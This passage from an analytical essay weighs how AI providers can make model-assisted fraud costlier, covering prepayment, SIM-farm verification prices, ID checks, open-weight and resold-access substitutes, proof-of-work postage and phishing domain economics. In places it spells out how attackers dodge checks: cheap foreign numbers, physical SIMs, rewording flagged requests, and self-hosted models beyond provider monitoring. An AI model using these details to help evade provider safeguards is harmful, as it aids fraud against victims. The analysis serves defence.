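Prepayment is more useful against fraud than a price increase because an attacker whose account is closed early loses the unspent credit, assuming the provider keeps it. Honest customers eventually use the credit they buy, so prepaying costs them nothing extra. Five dollars buys about 52,000 short messages on GPT-6 Luna. If OpenAI closed the account after 1,000 messages, the attacker would lose $4.90, or about half a cent per message. If it closed the account after five, the loss would be about $1 per message. Falling token prices don't reduce this loss, because more of the credit is still unspent when the account closes. However, the loss doesn't apply on free tiers, and an attacker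 who pays with a stolen card loses nothing.

### The price of a phone number

OpenAI verifies phone numbers, normally by text message, with WhatsApp as an alternative in 12 countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria (OpenAI, *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?*). Criminals can pay to get past phone checks, much as they once paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. The best evidence on the price is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI).

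In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues introduced an index that records the daily price of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The sellers run "farms" of SIM cards and virtual phone numbers. A buyer picks a platform and a country, and receives a number and the code that the platform sends to it.

COTSI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and examined the ten largest. They chose those that published prices and stock and whose verifications were of comparable quality. They left out, or kept in reserve, several that seemed to be reselling other sellers' stock. A script collects the data, and the average for a country or platform gives more weight to offers with more verifications in stock.

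University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the averages for the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification to buy one. They think this probably discourages abuse there, and Min reports in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* that they favour SIM regulation and identity checks for this reason. The explanation is plausible, but the index covers only asking prices and doesn't measure how many accounts people buy or how they use them. Prices in Japan could also be high partly because few sellers stock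 Japanese numbers.

The platform averages range from 8 cents for Meta, Grindr and Shopify to 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The index also tracks OpenAI, but the published averages include no figure for it or any other AI provider, so the national averages are only a rough guide to what a phone check adds to the price of an AI account. If anything, they may be too high. Anton Dek, one of the researchers, explains that a SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so sellers already have numbers to use when another service introduces a phone check. They recover the card's cost on the platforms in highest demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and everything they earn from the others is extra.

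An attacker also needs only a number from the cheapest country the provider accepts, so high prices in Japan don't protect a provider that also accepts British numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification in the country concerned rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp show users each other's phone numbers, so a foreign number would look suspicious. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about American politics without most readers noticing. Fraudsters who use a language model can also use foreign numbers, because the victim never sees the number behind the AI account.

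The list price understates the cost when verifications fail. The researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms can often recognise and block cheap virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. If the buyer pays 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account costs $1.24 at a 21% success rate and 29 cents at 90%. A platform that learns to reject virtual numbers can therefore raise the price of an account without asking more of honest users.

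Phone checks also cost the provider money. Twilio, which runs them for other companies, charges 5 cents per successful verification plus 0.83 cents per US text message. The provider therefore pays nearly 6 cents for every new user, including honest ones, to add 10 to 26 cents to a dishonest user's costs.

Governments can act on the same market. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned registration on behalf of third parties, the sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025. Sellers based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries, so buyers could switch to those.

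### Identity documents

A document check makes accounts scarcer than a phone check does, because another SIM card is easier to buy than another passport. OpenAI introduced a document check for API customers in April 2025, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. OpenAI's current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, require the customer to photograph an original government-issued document and, if OpenAI asks, take a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital identity cards. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify several may lead to a block. Some products also require a business check, which can include company registration and tax records.

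The limit of one account per person matters more than the document check, because it forces an attacker to use a new identity to replace each closed account. Without the limit, an attacker could reuse one real passport for hundreds of accounts, and the cost per account would be close to zero.

Nobody has published a market price for a verified OpenAI account. The closest figure in the evidence on fraud is the $70 to $100 that scam compounds paid for a social media or dating profile with a bought identity. An organised group may be able to get verified accounts more cheaply by using its own workers' identities. A compound with 300 workers has up to 300 faces and sets of documents, but it can use each only once.

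The check applies only to certain products, features and models. A customer who fails it can keep whatever access they already have, so it makes only the most capable models harder to get. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company may also ask any user for a government document and makes no exceptions. OpenAI can limit this request to accounts that already look suspicious, which spares most honest users the trouble.

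Document checks exclude some honest people along with the fraudsters. OpenAI accepts documents only from the countries it supports, and nobody can manually overrule a failed check. An honest person who is wrongly rejected may have no other way to get verified, while a professional fraudster can try again with someone else's passport.

### Why checks and detection multiply each other

Identity checks raise *A*, and detection lowers *N* because it leads the provider to close accounts. The table shows how much the account adds to the cost of each attempt at four account prices. The last price is the lower end of what the compounds paid for a profile, used here as a stand-in for the price of an account with a document check.

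| Account price | Closed after 1,000 attempts | Closed after 100 attempts | Closed after 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (British phone number) | 0.01 cents | 0.1 cents | 2 cents |
| 26 cents (American phone number) | 0.026 cents | 0.26 cents | 5.2 cents |
| $4.93 (Japanese phone number) | 0.49 cents | 4.9 cents | 99 cents |
| $70 (document check, assumed) | 7 cents | 70 cents | $14 |

A 26-cent verification adds 0.026 cents per attempt if the account lasts for 1,000 attempts. If it lasts for only five, the verification adds 5.2 cents, about 500 times the model's price for a short message. Raising the account price to $4.93 adds only half a cent per attempt if accounts still last for 1,000 attempts, but 99 cents if they last for five. The two measures multiply each other's effect, so a provider gains most by improving the weaker one. Fast detection achieves little when a replacement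 account costs ten cents, as does a strict document check when fraudsters can use the account for months.

Identity checks also burden fraudsters more than honest customers. An honest customer goes through the check once and keeps the account for years, while a fraudster has to pass it again after every closure. A token price, by contrast, costs heavy honest users the most. Identity checks can still hurt honest customers when a provider closes their accounts by mistake. A provider that closes accounts after five suspicious messages has very little evidence for each decision, and a wrongly banned customer who has used up their one verification may be unable to return.

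It isn't known how many attempts fraudsters get from an account in practice, but one case suggests that the number can be large. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT accounts that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. If we guess that one attempt in 100 succeeded and that the group had 50 accounts, 300 victims a month would mean 30,000 attempts, or 600 per account, and even a $4.93 account would have added less than a cent per attempt. The real number of attempts per account may have been far higher, because the group also used ChatGPT for advertisements, and one advertisement reaches many people.

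### The ceiling set by substitutes

However high a provider raises these costs, an attacker will pay them only while the provider's model remains the best option. Let *p*₁ and *C*₁ be the conversion rate and cost per attempt with the provider's model before any extra charge, and *p*₂ and *C*₂ the same quantities with the best substitute. With revenue *R* per victim, the attacker stays as long as the charge is below

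(*C*₂ − *C*₁) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *R*.

The first bracket is what the attacker saves by staying with the provider, and the second is the gain from using a more convincing model. Suppose a marketplace fraud brings in $35 per victim, and the provider's model succeeds once in 100 attempts but the substitute once in 125. The provider's model earns 35 cents per attempt instead of 28, so the attacker would pay up to 7 cents more per attempt for it, even if the two cost the same to run. If the models are equally convincing, the second bracket is zero and only the difference in cost is left. Squire's marketplace simulation showed that a more expensive model doesn't necessarily get an attacker better results.

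For an attacker who needs short messages of ordinary quality, the closest substitute for one provider's model is another provider's. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna have identical token prices. If OpenAI alone added a charge, the attacker could avoid it with just an Anthropic account.

If all the providers acted together, attackers could turn to an open-weight model on rented hardware. Goldenits, König and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection*, rented an Nvidia A100, an AI chip, for €1.40 an hour. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that Llama 3.3, a mid-sized open-weight model, produces 190 tokens a second on one such chip. At those rates, an attacker could generate about 5,000 short messages an hour for 0.03 cents each, which is three times the price of GPT-6 Luna but still very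 little.

Owning the hardware costs less per message for anyone who sends enough of them. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis* puts the hardware for Llama 3.3 at $15,000 and for Kimi K2, a much larger open-weight model, at $240,000. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) calculates that a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips costs $1.013 million over five years, or 38 cents a minute. If it wrote 1,000 short messages a minute, each would cost about 0.04 cents. Both the per-minute and per-message costs assume the server stays busy.

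A fraudster is more likely to use smaller hardware. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examines a $2,000 gaming graphics card. With heavy use over two years, the card and its electricity cost at most about 6 cents per million tokens, or less than 0.003 cents per short message. The paper describes its electricity figures as a best case, and the calculation leaves out the operator's time.

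How soon owned hardware pays for itself depends on what it replaces. Goldenits and colleagues estimated that buying an Nvidia H100, a faster chip that costs €27,000 to €39,000, becomes cheaper than using OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4-turbo at 2025 API prices after 625 million to 3.6 billion tokens. That estimate looks too low even for those models. By the study's own figures, 9.6 million tokens would have cost about €31 on GPT-4o and €109 on GPT-4-turbo. At those rates, before counting electricity, a €27,000 chip would break even with GPT-4-turbo after about 2.4 billion tokens, and a €39,000 chip would break even with GPT-4o after about 12 billion.

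At today's prices, the break-even point is much higher. The next table shows how many short messages an attacker must send before hardware costs less than GPT-6 Luna, ignoring electricity, and how a charge of one cent per message would change that number.

| Hardware | Messages needed at today's price | Messages needed with a one-cent charge |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card, $2,000 | 21 million | 200,000 |
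| H100, about $31,000 | 320 million | 3.1 million |

An attacker who sends 100,000 messages a day would recover the cost of the graphics card in almost seven months at today's token price, and in two days with the charge. Cheap tokens give attackers a reason to stay with a provider that can read their messages, tell other companies about them and close their accounts. A charge large enough to raise costs significantly pushes high-volume attackers to use their own hardware, where no provider can monitor or block them.

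Attackers can use stolen access instead of buying their own, and its cost hardly depends on the token price. A higher token price therefore makes stolen access more attractive to buyers who would otherwise have paid the list price. In November 2026, a customer on Google's developer forum reported about 50,000 Canadian dollars of unauthorised Gemini use on one account. This is a single, unconfirmed complaint, but that sum would pay for 5 million messages at one Canadian cent each. Spending caps reduce what a thief can get from an account.

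An anonymous advertisement from June 2026, *Fable 5 Pricing + Cost Calculator*, offered resold access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about 70% below the list price. It doesn't show whether the seller delivered that model or how they obtained the access. If such offers are genuine, a short message that costs one cent at list price would cost these buyers about 0.3 cents.

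Human labour sets the highest limit on the price attackers would pay for a model. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, a person who writes one message a minute costs 3.75 cents per message. Attackers would pay a provider almost that much, but only if they could not use an open-weight model or resold access, which are at least ten times cheaper. For phone calls, the same person costs 3.75 cents a minute, less than the 5 cents OpenAI charges for GPT-Live. A fraudster who can hire callers at that wage therefore already has no financial reason to automate them at OpenAI's price. At the average American wage, a caller costs 58 cents a minute, far more than the model.

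## Setting a charge without knowing the attacker's margin

A provider can look up much of the cost of substitutes for its model, but it can't see what a fraud attempt earns, so it doesn't know how high a charge would have to be to deter fraud. Designers of email systems had the same problem in the 1990s, when they first proposed charging senders for every message.

### Postage paid in computing time

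Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for every email, as a charge that involves no money. The puzzle would take a while to solve but almost no time to check. One of their puzzles is a square root in remainder arithmetic. For example, the task might be to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by the prime number 23. The number 6 works, because 36 − 23 = 13, and checking it takes one multiplication. Finding an answer is easy with a prime as small as 23, but takes about a thousand multiplications when the prime has 1,024 binary digits.

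The puzzle depends on the text, the time and the recipient's address, so the sender can't reuse a solution for somebody else. At ten seconds per puzzle, a person who writes a few letters a day would hardly notice, but a million emails would keep one computer busy for almost four months. Under Dwork and Naor's scheme, recipients could exempt the people they regularly hear from, and the authority running the scheme could use a secret shortcut to solve the puzzles for bulk senders for a fee.

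*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler puzzle that Back had proposed in 1997 without knowing of the earlier work. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of zeros and ones that looks random. The sender's computer appends a number to the recipient's address and the date, computes the hash, and tries new numbers until the hash begins with enough zeros. Twenty zeros take about a million (2^20) tries on average, and each further zero doubles the work. Recipients can therefore require as much work as they like, but they still have to decide how much to require.

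### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004) tried to calculate it in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*. They published the paper in May and corrected it in September after a reader found an arithmetic mistake. The calculation below is from the September version.

Suppose spammers buy their own computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, electricity adds 25 cents and the internet connection up to 25 cents. A spammer who runs 100 machines and wants to earn $100 a day needs another dollar from each. If the spammer charges 0.005 cents per email, each machine must send 40,000 emails a day to bring in $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes just over two seconds per email would keep the machine below that number.

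But spammers might respond by raising their prices. Some had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that advertisers could afford this again. If three emails in 100,000 led to a sale, an advertiser would need a profit of $33 per sale, which is less than the $50 that a mortgage lead was worth. (The May version uses a slightly lower response rate and gives the necessary profit as $4.35, but at that rate it should be about $43.) At 0.1 cents per email, a machine covers its $2 a day by sending only 2,000 emails, so the puzzle has to take 43 seconds.

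Spammers can also hijack other people's computers, and then the puzzle costs them nothing, but it still limits how many emails each machine can send. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million hijacked machines, each of which would have had to send 47,000 emails a day to produce all the spam of June 2004. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to take almost six minutes per email, so that each machine could send only 250 a day.

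| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit as a multiple of honest use | 8, allowing for slower machines | 4 |
| Honest customers over the limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |

Honest use here means 60 emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which is Laurie and Clayton's estimate for an average computer. The last row comes from one weekday's records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Its percentages understate how many customers would be delayed, because many people switch on their computer and send all their email at once. At 11 emails an hour, roughly the hourly equivalent of 250 a day, the puzzle would have held up 13% of customers. (The September version lists the hourly percentages in an order that doesn't fit the limits, but the May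 version paired 13% with 11 emails an hour.) Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle for every email was not viable, because it would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between the puzzle difficulty that honest senders can handle and the difficulty that spammers can.

The 43-second figure assumes that spam earns 0.1 cents per email, which was probably far too high. Four years later, Storm's pharmacy campaign brought in $7.86 per million emails, 127 times less. At that rate, a machine costing $2 a day would have to send about 254,000 emails a day to break even, and a puzzle taking a third of a second, which hardly any honest sender would notice, would prevent it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Storm's emails had to get past the filters of 2008, and spam would earn more if puzzles replaced filters. Still, an error this large in the assumed revenue determines whether the scheme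 looks harmless to honest senders or unworkable.

The 346 seconds depends only on how many computers spammers control, so better data on revenue would not have reduced it. Laurie and Clayton used the spread of a single virus among the British provider's customers to estimate that three million machines were infected worldwide. With three million machines instead of one million, the limit would fall to 83 emails a day per machine, barely above the average for honest senders.

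### Charging only suspicious senders

Liu and Camp (2006) accepted these requirements in *When Proof of Work Works* but dropped the assumption that everybody faces the same puzzle. Their targets, taken from the May version, were at least 346 seconds per email for spammers and at most about 50 for honest senders. Their earlier paper, *Proof of Work can Work* (2006), made the puzzle gradually easier as a sender built up a good record. The later scheme has just two levels. A puzzle normally takes ten seconds, but once a filter suspects spam, the sender has to solve 350-second puzzles for 14 emails. New senders also start at the higher level.

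In their simulation, the filter recognised 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest email. Spammers then needed 349 seconds per email on average and honest senders 52. A short formula reproduces these averages. If the filter flags a share *q* of a sender's emails and each flag makes *m* emails expensive, the expensive share of all the sender's emails is

*m* × *q* / (*m* × *q* + 1 − *q*).

For an honest sender with *q* = 0.01 and *m* = 14, this comes to 12%. Someone who sends only spam is almost always in the expensive state, even if the filter is poor. With a slightly harder puzzle and a penalty of ten emails, Liu and Camp found that spammers would still need 347 seconds per email even if the filter missed nearly two thirds of the spam.

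Mistakes about honest senders do much more damage. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of honest email instead of 1%, the formula would give an average of 154 seconds per email, which limits a computer running nonstop to 560 emails a day. The delay also comes all at once, since 14 puzzles of 350 seconds take 82 minutes. At an error rate of 1%, someone sending 100 emails a day would face such a delay nearly every day. Liu and Camp took their error rates from companies that sell spam filters, and they concede that the published rates may be goals as much as measurements. They also assumed that everybody adopts the scheme at once, which they admit almost never happens.

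In CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email*, John Levine objected that spammers probably hijack far more computers than they use at any one time, so they could look up which ones have a good reputation and send from those. The innocent owner would then get the six-minute puzzles. A commenter replied that an ordinary home computer sends too little email to have much of a reputation to steal. That is a fair point about email, but it is less reassuring for a company whose customers' accounts have long and busy histories, because charging by reputation makes a stolen account with a good record more valuable.

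Levine also asked why anyone who needs filters anyway would bother with puzzles. According to the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto, a few large email services did bring most spam under control with machine learning and reputation systems, without any postage. A charge can still give a filter a milder penalty than blocking, because a legitimate email charged by mistake arrives late rather than possibly never. A service can therefore charge on evidence too weak to justify blocking. Websites already do something like this when they show a suspicious visitor a CAPTCHA, a kind of test that Camp and Liu (2007), in *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work*, count as a form of proof of work.

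### What a charge costs honest users

A company that sells access to a language model has the same choice between charging everyone and charging only suspects. If attackers have no substitute, a uniform charge of *t* per attempt removes *F*(*t*), the share of fraudulent attempts with a margin below *t*. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts across four kinds of fraud.

| Attempts | Margin per attempt | Total profit |
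|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5 cents | $30 |
| 300 | 35 cents | $105 |
| 90 | $1.63 | $147 |
| 10 | $12 | $120 |

A charge of 36 cents would stop 90% of the attempts, but those attempts account for only a third of the profit. The charge would have to exceed $12 to stop the last ten. The provider can't see this table, so it doesn't know what the next increase would achieve.

Honest users also pay a uniform charge. A charge of 35 cents per request would roughly equal the attacker's margin on AI-written phishing at the lowest payment rate that Heiding and colleagues considered. Nobody has published the share of requests that are fraudulent, but if it were one in 100,000, and each attempt took one request, honest users would pay about $35,000 in charges for every fraudulent attempt. At that lowest payment rate, a phishing email takes in only 44 cents on average, before the attacker's costs.

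Any of the $35,000 spent as computing time on puzzles is lost, but any paid in money goes to the provider, which could return it through lower prices elsewhere. The real loss is the honest uses that stop because they are worth less than 35 cents. At current prices, nearly all honest uses would stop, since a short message costs a hundredth of a cent on a small model.

Now suppose the provider charges only for requests its software flags, and the software flags 80% of fraudulent requests and 1% of honest ones. To cost an attacker an average of 35 cents per request, the charge has to be 35 / 0.8, or about 44 cents. Honest users pay it on about 1,000 of their 99,999 requests, a total of roughly $440 per fraudulent attempt.

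In general, if a share *f* of requests is fraudulent and the software flags a share *u* of the fraudulent requests and *v* of the honest ones, honest users pay

*t* × (*v* / *u*) × (1 − *f*) / *f*

for each fraudulent attempt. A uniform charge is the case in which *u* and *v* are both 1.

| Fraud flagged | Honest use flagged | Charge per flagged request | Honest users pay per fraudulent attempt |
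|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 35 cents | $35,000 |
| 35% | 1% | $1 | $1,000 |
| 80% | 1% | 44 cents | $440 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 44 cents | $44 |
| 80% | 0.001% | 44 cents | 44 cents |

Raising the detection rate above 80% improves the result only a little, because the rate can't exceed 100%. The false-flag rate can be reduced much further, and each tenfold reduction cuts the cost to honest users by 90%. Honest users would pay no more than the fraudulent attempt would have earned only if the software flagged about one honest request in 100,000. Even at a false-flag rate of 1%, the software flags 1,250 honest requests for every fraudulent one.

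### How attackers would avoid the charge

The example also assumes that attackers pay whenever the software flags them. If the provider announces the charge before it answers, the attacker can withdraw the request, reword it and try again. If each try has an 80% chance of being flagged, the attacker needs five tries on average to get a request through without being charged.

The provider can prevent this by penalising the account, much as Liu and Camp penalise the sender for 14 emails. But an attacker will abandon the account once the penalty exceeds the price of a new one. Fourteen requests at 44 cents cost $6.16, whereas an American phone verification costs about 26 cents. The penalty therefore works only if new accounts also start on expensive terms or cost more to open.

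Goodman and Rounthwaite (2004), in *Stopping Outgoing Spam*, designed a charge of this kind for free email services such as Hotmail. They suggested requiring one CAPTCHA for every 100 messages, but only for a user's first 1,000 messages. They estimated that solving a CAPTCHA costs at most 2 cents and that one spam message in 1,000 leads to a complaint. The service closes the account after a complaint, so many spammers would lose their account before the CAPTCHAs stopped.

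They calculated that a spammer would pay just over 0.012 cents per message if a complaint took two days to take effect and the limit was 100 messages a day. If the CAPTCHAs never stopped, the spammer would pay 0.02 cents per message. An honest user who sends 10,000 messages over the years pays 20 cents in total, or 0.002 cents per message, about a sixth of what the spammer pays. The service doesn't have to judge any message in advance, because accounts that close early cost the most per message.

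This depends on complaints reaching the right company. The recipient of a spam email can see which service sent it, but a fraud victim usually can't tell which language model wrote the messages. If only one message in 100,000 got an account closed, the spammer in this example would pay about 0.0002 cents per message, a tenth of what the honest user pays. In that case, a charge on new accounts falls mainly on people who use the service little.

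Goodman and Rounthwaite also suggested adjusting the charge to what a message could earn. Plain text without links, phone numbers or suspicious words doesn't sell well. If such messages get a tenth of the usual response, a service can let users send ten times as many for the same charge without making spam profitable. The software has to estimate how much a message would be worth to a criminal, which may be easier than deciding whether the sender is one. Meta also uses a conditional charge when it raises advertising prices for suspected scammers, but it bases the increase on suspicion rather than on what the ad could earn.

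### What attackers' spending reveals

Attackers' earnings are hidden, but some of their purchases are visible. An attacker who keeps paying for phone numbers, profiles or infected computers presumably earns at least enough to cover them, so their prices give a lower bound on the revenue from an attempt. They don't show the margin, because an attacker who spends 35 cents per attempt on accounts may earn 36 cents or $36.

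The bound can be very loose. *ViceROI*, a study of click fraud (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2013), cites a price of 18 cents for each newly infected computer in 2011. If a botnet's owner keeps 3.6 cents of a ten-cent click, as in the earlier example of a revenue split, five clicks cover that price. One cautiously run botnet made a single click a day from each address. At that rate, a computer infected for 100 days would bring in $3.60, 20 times its price.

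A fall in price can give more information about the attacker's margin. Goodman and Rounthwaite quote a former spammer who used to charge $900 per million emails and later saw prices as low as $25. If an advertiser had found $900 worth paying and its revenue per million emails had not changed, it could have paid a new charge of $875 per million on top of the $25 price. This estimate depends on unchanged revenue, though, and spam may have become cheap because it sold less.

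The prices are harder to interpret when attackers steal accounts or computing power, because there may be no price to observe however much the fraud earns. Cheating among criminals also hides part of the cost. In Herley and Florêncio's example, 80% of the stolen card numbers on sale are worthless, so a buyer who pays $3.50 per number pays $17.50 for each one that works. Hopeful beginners keep buying at a loss, so for them the price overstates what the fraud earns.

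Published prices may also be wrong. Goodman and Rounthwaite collected theirs from press interviews with spammers, "who are not known for their honesty", and found figures from $12.50 to $900 per million emails. Even the lowest is more than Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per million emails a few years later. A service that had treated these prices as a lower bound on revenue would have overestimated Storm's by 60% to more than a hundredfold. A charge based on that estimate would have been higher than needed to stop the spam, and honest senders would have faced it too.

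### High earnings as a warning sign

Dave and colleagues avoided having to estimate margins by looking for suspiciously high returns. A website owner who arranges false clicks on advertisements risks prosecution, and would have little reason to take that risk if honest publishing paid as well. Cheats should therefore earn more relative to their costs than honest publishers do, however they produce the clicks.

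An advertising network can't see a publisher's costs, so the researchers used revenue per visitor instead. Their program adds up what each visitor's clicks earned a publisher and compares the distribution of these totals with the distribution for publishers the network trusts. If the difference is large enough, the network ignores the clicks in the abnormal part of the distribution. The comparison uses logarithms because publishers range from personal blogs to companies worth billions.

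The researchers tested ViceROI on three weeks of records from a large ad network in January 2013. When set to flag no more than 0.5% of valid clicks, it caught 23.6% of the known click fraud. Only one of the network's nearly 100 existing filters did better, and it looked for a single kind of attack from particular addresses. ViceROI found at least six kinds, including fraud that used infected computers and browser add-ons that insert ads into other companies' pages. The network's records of fraud were incomplete, so the researchers supplemented them with ads made of nonsense words, which few people would click on purpose.

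The program missed three quarters of the known fraud, but evading it is expensive for the publishers it does catch. In simulations, a flagged publisher who mixed false clicks with honest traffic escaped detection only when about half the traffic was honest. One who spread the same clicks over more infected computers needed about 100 times as many computers. At 18 cents per computer, 10,000 cost $1,800 and a million cost $180,000. This expense acts as a charge that rises with the fraudster's excess earnings, and the ad network does not have to calculate those earnings.

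If Herley and Florêncio are right that competition leaves most fraudsters with ordinary earnings, a search for unusually high profits will miss most of them. But it should find the few who earn a great deal. A small charge wouldn't drive those few out of business, so the two approaches would complement each other.

A company that sells access to a language model would find it hard to copy ViceROI, because the company sees only what its customers spend, while an advertising network pays its publishers and can see what they earn. The company could look for accounts that keep paying a charge most people would avoid, but a law firm with an urgent document might pay it as readily as a fraudster. The marketplaces, banks and payment companies that handle the victims' money are better placed to notice unusual earnings.

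### Why attackers switch more readily than they stop

The provider could also raise the charge in steps and watch how much suspicious use remains. Attackers who stay must have a margin at least as large as the charge, but those who leave may have either lost their margin or found something cheaper.

Derived demand is demand for something that people buy only to produce something else. Alfred Marshall's example was the plasterer. If plasterers raise their wages, a house costs only slightly more, so builders put up almost as many houses and need almost as much plastering. Builders would hire far fewer plasterers only if they had another way to finish a wall. A fraudster's demand for a language model is also derived, since the model is one of several things a fraud attempt requires.

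Let *s* be the model's share of the cost per attempt. A 1% rise in its price raises the cost per attempt by *s*%. Let *η* be the percentage by which attempts fall when their cost rises by 1%, and *e* the percentage by which attackers reduce their use of this model in favour of something else, for a given number of attempts. For a small price rise of 1%, use of the model falls by about

*s* × *η* + *e* percent.

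The first term measures attempts that stop, and *e* measures attempts that continue without this provider.

In the earlier marketplace example, each conversation costs about 0.4 cents for GLM-5.3 and 35 cents for the seller's profile, so the model accounts for 1.1% of those costs. Nobody has measured the other two quantities for fraud, so suppose that *η* is 2 and *e* is 5. A 1% rise in the model's price then reduces use of the model by about 5% and the number of attempts by 0.02%. For each attempt that stops, more than 200 move to a substitute.

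If attackers had no substitute, *e* would be zero, and they would hardly react to a higher price. Doubling the price of the model would add 0.4 cents to a cost of 35.4 cents per attempt and reduce attempts by about 2%, so the provider would see fraudsters paying much more for the model and committing nearly as much fraud. To raise the cost per attempt by 10%, every supplier would have to increase its price almost tenfold.

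Raising the model's price reduces attempts more when the model accounts for most of the cost. If a ten-minute phone call costs 50 cents for the voice model and 10 cents for everything else, the model's share is 83%, and with the same *η* of 2, a 1% price rise reduces attempts by about 1.7%. Attackers who can hire cheap callers would still switch to them. The formula describes small changes among many attackers with different costs. A single attacker is more likely to change nothing until a substitute becomes the better choice, and then stop using the model completely.

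Goodman and Rounthwaite set two targets for email services. The lower one is to make spamming through the service cost more than buying a domain and running a mail server, which will usually make spammers leave. The higher one is to make it cost more than the spam earns, so that they have no reason to send it. A service can estimate the cost of a domain and a server from public prices, and driving spammers out reduces its work on complaints and keeps other companies from blocking its customers' email. Making spam unprofitable would require knowing what it earns, and much of the benefit would go to people who aren't the service's customers. A service that judges its charge by the abuse remaining on its own system will therefore tend to stop raising it once spammers have moved elsewhere.

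## What happened when other services raised the cost of abuse

Domain registrars, advertising platforms and email services have all tried to make abuse more expensive. Their experience shows fairly clearly that abusers leave a service that does this. There is much less evidence on whether they stop abusing services altogether, because finding out requires counting abuse on other services too.

### Where phishers buy their domain names

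Phishers constantly need new domain names because blocklists soon make each one useless. They buy the names from registrars, which sell them under endings such as .com and .top. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined which features of a registrar or an ending are associated with more phishing.

The researchers collected 534,000 phishing links reported between August 2023 and January 2024, which led to 108,000 domain names. Many belonged to honest owners whose websites criminals had broken into. To exclude these, the researchers kept only names that were less than 90 days old when they appeared on a blocklist and that went offline within a month of being listed. They had price data for 14,474 of the remaining names, from 31 registrars and 165 domain endings. They recorded 73 features, including daily prices, payment methods, free extras and identity checks. They tested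 some of the checks themselves, for example by trying to put the name "facebook-login-page" in a shopping basket.

For the main analysis, they condensed the 73 features into 14 and counted the malicious names in each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending. Their regression has the form

expected count = *e*^(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₄*x*₁₄),

where each *x* is a feature and each *b* is a number estimated from the data. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the expected count by *e*^*b* if the other features stay the same. For the discount in dollars, *b* is 0.398 and *e*^0.398 is about 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount goes with 49% more malicious names. The regression is a negative binomial one, which suits counts that vary far more than chance alone would produce. Here, 20 of the 1,066 combinations account for more than half of the malicious names.

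A second regression compares the malicious names with about 15,400 honest ones to estimate how each feature changes the odds that a name is malicious.

| Feature | Number of malicious names | Odds that a name is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Discount larger by $1 | +49% | +1.3% |
| Price lower by $1 | +6.6% | no clear difference |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% | −19% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% | no clear difference |
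| Automated registration or account creation | +401% | no clear difference |
| Free web hosting | +88% | no clear difference |
| Slower takedown | almost none | no clear difference |

In the study's abstract, each dollar off the registration fee is associated with 49% more malicious names, but that figure is for discounts specifically. A registration price that is one dollar lower is associated with only 6.6% more. Taken literally, the 49% would imply that a $10 discount multiplies phishing by more than 50. A phisher should care about the final price, whether or not it includes a discount, so the discount figure probably also reflects other things that go with promotions.

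The 401% figure for automated registration has a similar problem. None of the 14 features measures a registrar's size, and registrars with more customers usually have more phishers among them. If large registrars are also more likely to offer automated registration, their size explains part of the 401%. The comparison with honest names largely corrects for this, because the researchers sampled those names according to each registrar's market share. That comparison shows no clear effect of automated registration, but it covers only 38 registrars and could miss a real one.

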